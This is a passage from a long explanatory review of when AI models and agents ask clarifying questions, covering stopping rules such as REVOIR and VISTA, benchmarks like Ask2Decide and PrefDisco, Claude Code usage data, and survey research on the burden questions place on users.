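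REVOIR measures the burden on the user by word count. In the main tests, the user could read 100 words and write 50 per message without penalty. Beyond those lengths, the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1 at twice the length. It is calculated separately for each message, so a tenth short question adds no more than the first. *Value of Information* (2026) describes a similar rule with a fixed penalty per question, under which the assistant stops asking when no question is worth more than the penalty.

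### Ambiguous questions with one chance to answer

The test set contained 200 ambiguous questions with 380 intended meanings. GPT-4o-mini played the user, who knew the intended meaning, and also graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The assistant could ask up to ten clarifying questions, and its answer ended the conversation.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with two methods that keep the same kind of weighted guesses. REIGN scores a question by its expected information gain instead of its value, again minus the burden. The other method asks until entropy falls below a threshold tuned on separate questions. With GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant, all three methods gave about equally correct answers, but the other two asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

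With a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, they also varied the word budget:

| Method | Questions | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answering at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.94 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.57 | 0.553 |
| REIGN, smallest budget | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| REIGN, largest budget | 9.06 | 0.536 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 |
| Ordinary model, reasoning before each step | 3.80 | 0.541 |
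| Model shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

With the largest budget, REIGN asked nine questions and did no better than REVOIR with two. It kept asking as long as an answer would make it more certain. An assistant that follows information gain would ask the Lisbon user about breakfast for the same reason.

The improvement over answering at once was small, however. REVOIR's first two questions raised the score by 0.042, or about 0.02 each. With a penalty larger than that for each question, answering at once would have scored better than REVOIR at every budget tested. The ordinary model also did about as well as REVOIR when both asked nearly four questions. REVOIR came close to that score with half as many questions, but it processed four times as much text to do so.

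Sometimes an assistant can avoid the choice by covering several meanings in one answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered the Santa question by listing the actors in four versions. When the model used more than minimal reasoning, its immediate answers scored higher than any method that asked questions. The grading did not penalize long answers, so this finding is weak evidence about whether users would prefer a list. The finding also applies only to tasks where the assistant can deliver several results at once, which it should not do when booking a hotel, for example.

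### When a correction is cheaper than a question

In a second version of the test, the user could reject a wrong answer and explain in a sentence what they had meant, up to five times. Acting now is worth more here because a wrong answer can lead to a useful correction. To calculate this extra value, REVOIR subtracts the burden of a correction from the expected value of its next answer after that correction, then multiplies the result by the chance that the user makes one. It adds this to the value of acting now.

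With Llama-3.1-8B, the results changed as follows:

| Method | Questions when the answer was final | Questions when users could correct | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest budget | 1.94 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| REVOIR, middle budget | 4.43 | 2.23 | 1.32 | 3.54 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.57 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 3.85 |
| REIGN, middle budget | 6.88 | 6.84 | 1.29 | 8.13 |
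| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 11.86 |
| Ordinary model | 3.80 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 5.09 |

REVOIR asked about half as many questions as before. Its total of questions and corrections also fell, except at the smallest budget, and its answers were slightly more correct. The total rose for every other method. Even the ordinary model asked more questions, although it was told that the user would correct wrong answers and that it could therefore answer sooner. The entropy threshold doesn't account for corrections, and the assistant using it asked almost all of the ten questions allowed.

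The other methods did not behave this way with every language model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them except REIGN stopped asking once corrections were possible. Some models may already tend to answer first and wait for objections.

The hotel example shows when that habit makes sense. Suppose the user answers truthfully and a question lowers the score by *c*. The user bears that burden even if the assistant would have guessed right, which happens 70% of the time. If the assistant books near the venue at once, only the other 30% of cases need a correction. If each correction lowers the score by *k* and the user catches every mistake, booking first is better when

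0.3*k* < *c*.

When *c* is 0.05, *k* must be below 0.17. It might be that low for a booking the user can change with two taps, but not for one that takes a long phone call to change.

The user may also miss mistakes. If the user catches a share *s* of them, the average loss from booking first is 0.3 × (1 − *s*(1 − *k*)). With *k* at 0.1, booking first is better than asking only if the user catches more than about 93% of wrong bookings.

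REVOIR sets the chance of a correction to one minus the probability of its most likely guess. This formula doesn't estimate how attentive the user is, so it assumes that a user who meant something else will object. It can also count differences that don't matter. The most likely Lisbon goal has a probability of 0.4, so REVOIR would put the chance of a correction at 60%, although the area would be wrong only 30% of the time.

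People seem to object less often than the simulated user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues asked volunteers at their university to read conversations and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The volunteers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have accepted ten of the 18 answers it rejected. Most of those ten looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant, so a real user might have left with a wrong answer. Users who do object may not explain the problem, as in Tang and colleagues' planning tasks.

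If the room is non-refundable, an objection comes too late, so booking first loses the full 0.3. That is six times the burden of the question, so the assistant should ask. It may need to ask even when it is 95% sure of the area. At that level of certainty, booking first loses only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 if the room is refundable and the user is attentive. But if a mistake can't be undone and the user must also pay for a second hotel, the wrong area might score −1 instead of 0. Booking first then loses 0.05 × 2 = 0.10, twice the burden of asking. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) states the general principle that uncertainty matters most when mistakes are serious. An assistant therefore needs different certainty thresholds for reversible and irreversible actions.

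### More reasoning, fewer questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran the ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning, from none to very high. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, although reasoning at length before replying might be expected to help a model notice an ambiguous request. Its answers improved only a little with more reasoning, and not consistently. Other models followed a similar pattern.

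Their explanation is that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether a question would help. This fits the results, but they inferred it from how rarely the models asked. Gemini's lists suggest that some models also use the extra reasoning to cover more of the possible meanings, which makes a question less necessary. That can't fully explain GPT-5.4-mini's results, because its answers were clearly less correct than REVOIR's.

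Generating several replies and following the majority did not reliably help either. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best version of this method generated 20 replies per step and scored 0.564, slightly above REVOIR's best score of 0.553. It asked about as many questions as REVOIR but processed more than three times as much text.

REVOIR handled inattentive users better than the ordinary models did. The simulated user gave a dismissive reply, such as "Just go with your best guess", to 20% of questions in one test and to as many as 90% in others. Correctness held up for both REVOIR and REIGN, even though REVOIR's model of the user did not include such replies. The ordinary models' answers became visibly worse as dismissive replies became more common.

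### Preparing breakfast

REVOIR's other test came from *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in which an assistant prepares breakfast in a kitchen simulated in text. The assistant receives a short request, such as "Prepare omelet for breakfast", and must find the ingredients and carry out every step. Each of the 16 simulated users has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and five or six of them apply to a typical task. Small programs check afterwards which relevant preferences the assistant satisfied.

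Patel and colleagues found that ordinary language models asked too few questions and often did not follow the answers they received. They trained a better questioner, Reflection-DPO, using a "teacher" model that could see the user's preferences. Whenever the teacher chose a different action from the model in training, that model wrote a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice. For example, if the teacher added almonds to the cereal, the question might be about toppings. The question became a training example only if it made the teacher's action sufficiently more likely.

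REVOIR needs no such training. It keeps a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences, imagines a plan and its result, and estimates how many preferences the result would satisfy. For users whose profiles it had not seen, the results were:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary model | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
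| Model told to keep asking | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with other users' profiles as examples | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model told all the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

For users whose profiles had been available beforehand, REVOIR with examples satisfied 58.8% of preferences, while Reflection-DPO satisfied 44.1% and again asked about five times as many questions. In that test, REVOIR's prompt included the profile of the user it was serving, along with other users' profiles, so 56.0% is the fairer figure.

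The ordinary model asked just as few questions, so the stopping rule alone doesn't explain this result. The way REVOIR represented its beliefs about the user made a large difference. Another version weighed six complete profiles against each other instead of tracking each preference separately. Without examples, that version satisfied only 33.0% of preferences, no better than the ordinary model, but with examples it reached 50.2%. The value of asking depends on the possible preferences the assistant considers. A poor list leads to poor questions, as it did in BED-LLM's guessing games, and to breakfasts that suit the user less well.

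Each question in the breakfast test lowered the score by only 0.0005. With a penalty that small, REVOIR stopped after two questions because the expected gain from a third was almost zero, so the test shows little about how it would behave with a user who dislikes questions. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask along the way. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites evidence that the value of a clarification depends on when in the task it arrives. An assistant may not have a reason to ask about milk until it opens the fridge and finds three kinds.

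### Stopping when the questions become less informative

REVOIR needs an estimate of how good each outcome would be, but a simpler rule needs only the information that the questions provide. In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) used such a rule in a system that learns a person's values from a few survey answers and adjusts a language model's responses to fit those values.

VISTA describes a person by 32 numbers and keeps an uncertain estimate of each. Before asking a question, it estimates how much the answer to each remaining question would reveal about the person's answers to the questions it has to predict. This is the prediction-focused information gain on which Lisbon's breakfast question scored poorly. VISTA asks the question with the highest gain and stops when the highest remaining gain falls below a set fraction of the gain from that person's first question. For example, if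 the first question's gain is 0.20 bits and the fraction is a quarter, VISTA stops when no remaining question has a gain of at least 0.05 bits. Xu and colleagues chose the fraction by trying the rule on a separate group of people.

In Xu and colleagues' main test, the program looked up answers that 848 people in the United States and Britain had given to the World Values Survey. It could choose from about 131 questions per person. The researchers measured how much VISTA's predictions improved when it had a person's answers, and counted the improvement from the full questionnaire as 100%. One question gave 43.5% of that improvement, and two gave 70.1%. The stopping rule ended the questioning after 8.1 questions on average, at 93.5% of the full improvement. Continuing to ten questions raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, which could be chance.

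The full improvement was modest. In a related test of the part of VISTA that infers people's values, using all of a person's answers raised accuracy from 72.7% to 78.9%. On PrimeX, a smaller American survey about science, medicine and beliefs about the world, VISTA stopped after about eight of 33 questions, having achieved 62.5% of the possible improvement.

Xu and colleagues compared VISTA with a conventional adaptive test that stopped once its standard error fell below 0.30. On the World Values Survey, the conventional test stopped after 6.7 questions on average, with less than a third of VISTA's improvement. On PrimeX, its standard error typically stayed above 0.6, so it ran almost to the limit of ten questions. In a third experiment, on simulated people's food preferences, the stopping rule worked as intended, and the conventional test stopped earlier than VISTA.

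These results don't isolate the effect of the stopping rule. The conventional test also described each person by a single number, which can summarise arithmetic ability better than a mixture of views on religion, politics and trust. The test could estimate that number precisely and still predict the person's other answers badly. A fairer comparison would apply both stopping rules to the same belief about each person.

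VISTA's rule closely resembles the minimum information rule of adaptive testing, since both stop when the remaining questions would add little information, even if the estimate is still uncertain. VISTA sets its limit as a fraction of the first question's information, so a designer does not have to choose an amount for each new questionnaire. But the first question always passes this limit, so VISTA always asks at least one. If the best question is nearly useless, VISTA still asks it and may continue with others that are no better, whereas the minimum information rule could stop without asking anything.

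Luijten and colleagues tested a rule for stopping based on how much the last answer helped. It shortened the tests of children without symptoms from 12 items to as few as four. Even the mildest version changed those children's scores by more than three points, so small gains in precision from each answer can add up to a difference that matters.

### Four ways to stop

The experiments and the theory cover four kinds of stopping rule:

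| Rule | When the assistant stops | What it needs to know | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | After a set number of questions | Only the number | Asks too many questions when the goal is clear and too few when it is not |
| Certainty threshold | When entropy or the standard error is low enough | Reliable probabilities and a suitable threshold | Asks about details that don't affect the task, or never reaches the threshold |
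| Falling information | When the best remaining question would reveal too little | How likely each answer is and what it would reveal | Ignores how serious a mistake would be, and may always ask at least once |
| Value against cost | When no question would improve the outcome by more than its burden | All of this, plus a score for each outcome and the burden of a question | Goes wrong if those estimates are wrong, and may miss questions that are useful only together |

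Value against cost is the only one of the four rules that can account for corrections and irreversible actions, but it also depends most heavily on estimates that a language model has to invent. In the ambiguous-question test, REVOIR compared the best of five questions with a single answer. If all five questions are worthless but the estimates contain random errors, the highest-rated one will usually look worth asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues limited every method in that test to ten questions, and such a limit is a sensible addition to any of the last three rules. It keeps the conversation short when the estimates are wrong, and the assistant can apply it without learning more about the user.

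## Benchmarks and usage records: what current assistants ask

Unlike REVOIR, an ordinary assistant does not calculate the value of a question before asking it. What it asks depends on its training, instructions and settings. For example, GPT-5.4-mini asked less when it reasoned more. Benchmarks test an assistant's questioning on tasks where the researchers know what information is missing, and usage records show what happens with real users.

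### Finding the missing fact

Questions are easiest to grade when the task is missing exactly one fact and has only one right answer. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) made such tasks by removing one fact from puzzles. In its simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many she has now. The model picks from a list of options: ask nothing, ask how many eggs she had at the start, or ask how many she ate. It should ask how many she had at the start, because the request gives only the number she ate.

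In other tasks, the missing fact is one of dozens of candidates. One set gives rules about an imaginary person, such as "If Alice is jittery and strange, then Alice is stubborn", and the problem is to work out whether she has some other trait. Another shows part of an arrangement of blocks, and the problem is to find the shortest way to rearrange them. The model must pick the one unseen detail that would solve the problem, or choose "No questions needed".

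The best scores among these models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, were 94% on arithmetic word problems, 50% on the Alice problems and 47% on the blocks. When Li, Kim and Wang kept only the problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact, most models' scores rose by several points on the blocks but hardly changed on the Alice problems. So on the Alice problems, the models could reason through the rules but could not work out which fact they lacked.

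*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) extended these puzzles to cases with up to four missing facts and tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. These models nearly always solved the arithmetic problems, even with several quantities missing, so the team wrote harder ones. On Alice problems with two missing facts, models underestimated the number of missing facts about four times as often as they overestimated it. Telling them the number helped only slightly. They often answered before they had enough information, although they answered correctly when given all the missing facts.

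The number of questions a task needs can depend on the answers. Suppose a model must identify an animal that can swim and may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If it is a shark, asking whether it has gills is enough. If it is a turtle, the model must also ask about eggs and feathers. A model that expects to need only one question will get the shark right but may have to guess at the turtle.

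Models that asked a poor first question but kept looking for relevant facts ended up with enough information almost as often as those that began with the right question. Order mattered more in medical tasks based on diagnostic decision trees, where an early finding determines which later ones are relevant. In those tasks, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually learned everything it needed.

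In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) let the assistant write its own questions, which is harder than choosing from a list. They took ordinary test questions, had a language model remove important details, and kept a checklist of what was removed. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain became one about "a patient" with chest pain. Their benchmark records whether the assistant recovered every item on the checklist before answering, and whether it kept asking after it had them all.

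They also used the checklist to train a model. The model loses 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that addresses nothing on the list. It gains 0.8 for asking about some of the missing details and 1 for asking about all of them. This scheme discourages irrelevant questions but doesn't penalize the effort required of the user. A single question earns the most when it asks for everything at once, however long it takes to answer.

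### Facts that change the plan

Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks by Tang and colleagues, tests whether assistants can distinguish missing facts that would change the best plan from those that only sound important. The tasks include routing vehicles, scheduling crews and assigning nurses. Only the operator, who plays the user, knows about changes such as a broken truck, a closed road or a carer's lapsed certificate.

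The assistant can ask questions and run a solver before it submits a plan, and it is told that its first plan will count. If the operator rejects the plan, the assistant may revise it up to twice. The operator answers specific questions, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", but reveals nothing in response to general ones like "Any other constraints?" Without this rule, an assistant could collect every fact with one question. The rule also makes the test harder than some real conversations, since a real dispatcher would probably answer "Is anything different today?"

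A plan has a *loss* of 1 if it is unworkable. Otherwise its loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. To find out how much a missing fact matters, the solver compares two versions of the problem, one with the fact and one without it. It looks for the plan that does least badly in whichever version suits it worse. The loss of that plan is the fact's *regret*:

Δ = min over plans *x* of max{loss of *x* without the fact, loss of *x* with the fact}.

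In the Lisbon example, the user's choice of area has a regret of 1, because a booking in either area fails completely if the user wants the other. Breakfast has a regret of 0, because the same booking is best either way. Unlike value of information, regret doesn't use probabilities, so it gives an unlikely possibility as much weight as a likely one.

One task shows why the solver has to check whether a price changes the plan, not just the profit. A factory is deciding how to blend sweets, and its records contain old prices for glucose syrup and maltose. With the true prices, the best possible profit is $2,800. If the old price of glucose syrup still held, it would be $3,250, but the best blend would be the same, so asking about that price cannot help. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, so asking about it is useful.

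A fact's regret also depends on what else the assistant knows. In a task about planning rides, the time by which vehicle 1 must return has a regret of 0.353 if the assistant knows only the records, but 0.007 if it knows every other fact. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, regret instead rises from 0 to 0.141 once the assistant knows the other facts. One-step lookahead would miss the ride limit, as it missed the questions about Ana and Ben.

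The benchmark contains 131 facts that change the best plan and 95 decoys, which take the same form but have zero regret. An assistant that asks about everything should learn both kinds at the same rate. Tang and colleagues tested four models, with these results:

| Model | Questions per task | Facts that mattered, learned | Decoys learned | First plan unworkable | Average loss of first plan | Average loss when told everything |
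|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Most of the loss in performance came from missing information. GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had all the facts, but more than half of its first plans were unworkable when it had to ask for them. The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the decoys. Even GPT-6.1 Sol's 11-point gap between relevant facts and decoys is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the two figures overlap.

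On 17 of the larger tasks, the preference for useful facts disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered, along with 39% of the decoys. Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to rank questions by regret before the assistant asks them, though they have not tested this.

After rejections and revisions, the average loss fell to between 0.42 and 0.45 for the first three models, and to 0.62 for GLM-5.3 Flash, which had asked almost no questions. Scoring only the final plan would therefore miss most of the difference in how well the models asked questions.

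### How people's answers differ from a simulated user's

In Tang and colleagues' study, 19 people played the operator and wrote 321 replies over 79 sessions. They were not experts in nursing rosters or delivery routes, so the researchers gave them the day's facts in writing and a check of each plan. They could also get hints about which fact a question concerned. The assistant in every session was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

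People's replies averaged 24 characters, not counting spaces and punctuation, compared with 35 for an ordinary simulated user. People gave slightly more facts per reply (1.36 against 1.24), which may help explain why the assistant's first plans failed less often with them. The largest difference came after a wrong plan, when 43% of people's replies left out the correcting fact, compared with 7% of the simulated user's. In those replies, people rejected the plan or gave a hint without explaining the problem, although they had the facts and the result of the check in front of them.

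This matters most for experiments in which the assistant acts first and waits for a correction. REVOIR's simulated user explained each rejection. If two in five real users say only that something is wrong, the assistant needs another question or guess, and acting first is less useful than the test suggests. How much less useful depends on the number of possibilities. If the user could mean either of two areas of Lisbon, a "no" to one identifies the other, but with four areas it leaves three.

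Tang and colleagues also cite comparisons by other researchers, who found that simulated users were more cooperative than real ones and more similar to one another in style, which made assistants look more successful. But the bias does not always favour the assistant, and in this study it did not favour the assistant's first plans.

They then built a more realistic simulated operator. For each reply, a program first picks a type of behaviour at random, such as accepting the plan, rejecting it, hinting at the problem or correcting it, in the proportions observed among participants. A language model then selects the facts that the assistant's message literally asks about, and a second call to the model writes a reply of suitable length. After a wrong plan, 48% of this operator's replies left out the correcting fact. Averaged over 11 measures, its behaviour differed from people's about half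 as much as the ordinary simulated user's did. In a separate check, 1.1% of its answers were wrong or invented.

The four models' scores come from tests with this operator. Tang and colleagues also ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 24 tasks with both operators:

| | Ordinary simulated user | Operator modelled on people |
|---|---|---|
| First plan unworkable | 14 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Final plan unworkable | 3 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
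| Final plan the best possible | 17 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

With one run per task, differences this small could be due to chance. But when the assistant received all the facts at the start, only one or two first plans were unworkable with either operator. A finding that large holds when the simulated user changes, while a lead of a few points for one method over another may not.

This evidence covers only facts that participants could read from a screen. Simulated and real users may differ more on preferences, because a simulated user with a written profile always has a preference to report.

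### When asking makes the answer fit worse

Preferences are the subject of *PrefDisco*, in which Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on ten sets of questions about mathematics, science, logic and everyday reasoning. The simulated users had personalities, backgrounds and preferences about how an assistant should explain things. Each model answered three times: without knowing anything about the user, after asking up to five questions, and with the user's full profile. Language models scored how well each answer fitted the user's preferences, weighted by their importance. The benchmark then calculates

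100 × (fit after asking − fit of the generic answer) / (fit with the full profile − fit of the generic answer).

A score of 100 means that the answer written after asking questions was as good as one written with the user's full profile, and a negative score means that it fitted the user worse than the generic answer. Suppose a worried patient gives reassurance a weight of 0.5, plain words 0.3 and brevity 0.2. The generic answer scores 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 on these criteria, or 3.5 overall. The assistant asks only about vocabulary, then writes a plainer but less reassuring answer that scores 2, 5 and 4, or 3.3 overall. If an answer written with the full profile would score 4.5, the result is −20.

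Of the 210 pairings of a model with a set of questions, 61 (29%) had a negative score. Each score averages many conversations, so the 29% is not the share of individual attempts that failed, although Bose and colleagues describe it that way. Claude Opus 4 improved on its generic answers in all ten sets, while o3 scored −50 on a set of logic questions. The highest score was 40, so the best pairing closed only two fifths of the gap.

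Li, Bose and colleagues attribute much of the failure to asking too few questions. The models asked about 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to tailor their answers better. But when the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, additional questions helped in social reasoning and hurt in mathematics and science. The models also seem to have had trouble using what they learned. Overall accuracy was 65.2% for generic answers, 61.8% when the models had the user's full profile and 60.1% when they asked questions. Two thirds of that drop occurred with the full profile, when the models asked nothing and were only tailoring answers to the user.

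These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the target is somewhat uncertain, since three people judging which preferences were relevant to a task agreed only moderately. The generic answer is also a weak baseline. In the CAPE experiments, which used simulated users from the same benchmark, answers written for the average user fitted much better than generic ones, without any questions. An assistant that beats a generic answer by asking questions could therefore still do worse than one that asks nothing but knows what most people like.

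### What a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records of real work from late 2025 and early 2026, including 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

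Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for a sample of stops and interruptions. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
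| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of stops were about a vague or incomplete request, the situation that most benchmarks test. Agents stopped almost three times as often to offer a choice between approaches. Many of these choices probably arise only after the agent has read the code, so neither the user nor the agent could have settled them at the start. Benchmarks that require all questions before the work begins don't test these choices.

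Many of the interruptions are corrections. In a few cases, the user's goal changed during the task, which value-of-information theory does not account for.

As people gained experience, they also moved from checking each step in advance to correcting the agent as it worked. New users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. This way of supervising suits software, where users can run the program to test it and can usually undo a change. Anthropic cautions that the shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

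### Permission and clarification

Claude Code asks both clarifying questions and requests for permission, which ask only whether the agent may do something. By default, the user must approve each action, including running commands, editing files and reading files outside the starting folder, according to the *Claude Code* page of the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT. Users can switch to automatic approval, or to a plan mode in which the agent behaves more like a simple chatbot.

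If a user approves an edit, the agent learns that the edit was acceptable, but not whether the user would have preferred another. The agent learns more from a refusal, especially if the user gives a reason. Frequent requests for permission can therefore take up much of a user's attention while the agent learns little about the goal.

*DelegationBench* tests the two kinds of question separately. It has 48 pairs of scenarios, and the scenarios in each pair differ in one respect, such as how serious a mistake would be or whether the user could undo it. In one pair, the agent is about to move a meeting to 3 p.m. One user asked for that, while the other only asked the agent to find and describe any conflicts. The second user's wishes are clear, but moving the meeting goes beyond the request, so the agent needs permission. Twelve other scenarios, including the one with two final reports, test whether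 the agent notices that information is missing.

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous and encourages other developers to do the same. It advises against requiring people to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. It puts more weight on whether people can see what the agent is doing and step in. This guidance doesn't specify how sure an agent should be before it guesses, a threshold that researchers try to calculate with decision theory.

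### What usage records leave out

A record of a question and its answer does not show whether the question was necessary. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks. The rise in questions on complex tasks could mean that the agent recognizes its own uncertainty, or that it asks at a steady rate per decision and complex tasks involve more decisions.

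Suppose an assistant asks 1,000 users which area of Lisbon they prefer, and all answer truthfully. About 700 choose the area near the venue, where the assistant would have booked anyway. The other 300 or so answers change the booking, but the log doesn't show which ones. If the assistant also recorded its best guess before asking, the company could count those cases.

It would still not know what would have happened to the 300 without the question. Some would have noticed the wrong hotel and changed it in a minute, and others would have found out on arrival. To measure the difference, a company could leave out the question for a random group of users and compare how the two groups' trips turned out. It could reasonably do this only where mistakes are easy to reverse.

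If Claude Code misunderstands a request and the user never notices, the log shows a finished task with no interruption, as it would if the agent had guessed correctly. A low interruption rate may therefore mean that the agent guesses well or that users are not checking its work.

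## Studies with people: what questions cost and what they bring

Researchers can tell from a log how long a user took to answer a question, but not how tiring the question was or whether the user would rather have skipped it. For that, they have to ask users or watch what users do when they are free to stop. Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades, because people who find a questionnaire tiresome often don't return it.

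### What makes a question a burden

The number of questions is the easiest part of the burden to measure. *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*, a review by Cochrane, which pools the results of health research, combined 72 trials with 84,954 participants. Shorter postal questionnaires multiplied the odds of a reply by 1.58. If 40% of people would return the long version, about 51% would return the short one.

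The trials disagreed widely, however. *Silence is golden, but my measures still see* found that the relative length of the questionnaires explained only about a quarter of the variation in the odds of a reply. *The effect of postal questionnaire burden on response rate and answer patterns* compared four pages of questions with eight among former intensive-care patients, and the shorter pack did not raise the response rate. *Impact of Length or Relevance of Questionnaires on Attrition in Online Trials* compared 10 additional items with 23 or 34, and the longer versions reduced follow-up by no more than about 2%.

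The difficulty of the questions may matter more than their number. *Electronic Questionnaires Design and Implementation* describes an experiment in which adding 12 easy questions, about six minutes' work, had no significant effect on how many people gave up. Adding 12 hard questions to an already difficult questionnaire made another 6% drop out. "Near the venue or in the old town?" is easier to answer than "What matters most to you in a hotel?", which takes more thought and more typing.

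Reading also takes effort. In the national survey reported in *Factors Influencing Response Rates in National Internet-Based Questionnaires*, many people gave up at the passages with the most text. But most of those who abandoned the questionnaire did so at the first item that needed an answer. For some people, being asked anything at all may be the main deterrent.

A question can also interrupt what the user is doing. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bailey and colleagues, who interrupted people either in the middle of a task or at a natural break. When interrupted mid-task, people worked more slowly, made more errors, and felt more discomfort and anxiety. If an assistant asks about the hotel as soon as the user makes the request, the user is still thinking about the trip, but an hour later they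 may have to break off from other work to answer.

Finally, users in some of the first experiments with language models complained about being asked things they had already answered.

Survey figures can't be used to predict how many questions a user will accept from an assistant, because most people who fill in a questionnaire get little in return, whereas a user who answers a clarifying question may get a better hotel. Satisfaction doesn't directly measure burden either. The 180 participants in *Is That Clear?* were more satisfied when the assistant asked two questions before answering, although they then checked its answers less.

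### The first trials with language models

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) compared answering a model's questions with writing out one's preferences unaided. They called their approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they liked to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. It asked open questions, asked yes/no questions, or made up examples for them to judge. Other participants wrote a short description of their preferences, and some judged existing articles. GPT-4 then predicted how each person would judge new cases. The study had 388 participants, with 19 to 31 for each combination of method and subject.

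The researchers counted six of ten comparisons in which GATE predicted people's judgments better than their own written descriptions did, and seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Yes/no questions did better than written descriptions in all three subjects, though the study was too small to be sure of this for the moral question. On a 1-to-7 scale of mental demand, participants generally rated GATE no higher than writing a description, and yes/no questions and made-up examples lower.

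An assistant that asks nothing therefore still burdens the user, who has to work out what to mention. People also overestimate how well they have done this. Participants who described their taste in articles rated how well their description covered it at 5.3 out of 7 on average, but at only 3.9 after judging some real articles. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

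GPT-4 chose GATE's questions without calculating what they would reveal. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added that calculation in a system called OPEN, which learns what news a person likes to read:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features an article might have, such as whether it discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. A statistical model gives each feature a weight for how much the user likes it, and keeps many possible sets of weights.
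3. The program compares pairs of options, each with two of the features, and picks the pair with the highest expected information gain. There are 990 such pairs.
4. GPT-4 turns the pair into a question with two example articles. The user picks one, and the program updates the weights.

About 40 people tried each version for five minutes, then chose between the articles in 15 pairs of real *New York Times* articles. OPEN's predictions improved more, and sooner, than those based on pairs GPT-4 chose by itself. Participants found the methods about equally demanding.

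Predictions were also significantly worse when participants saw a bare list of features instead of a written question, and one person reported being "thoroughly confused". Open questions from GPT-4 revealed more than paired choices when GPT-4 also made the predictions, but OPEN's statistical model can't use free-form answers. The open questions also drew complaints, including one that the chatbot kept asking the same thing in the same way, which the transcript confirmed.

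### A limit on the number of questions

Later assistants can do much more than recommend articles, and they have many more occasions to ask questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) set an *interruption budget*, a maximum number of questions per task. They tested eight language models on 382 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel, telecoms and online shopping.

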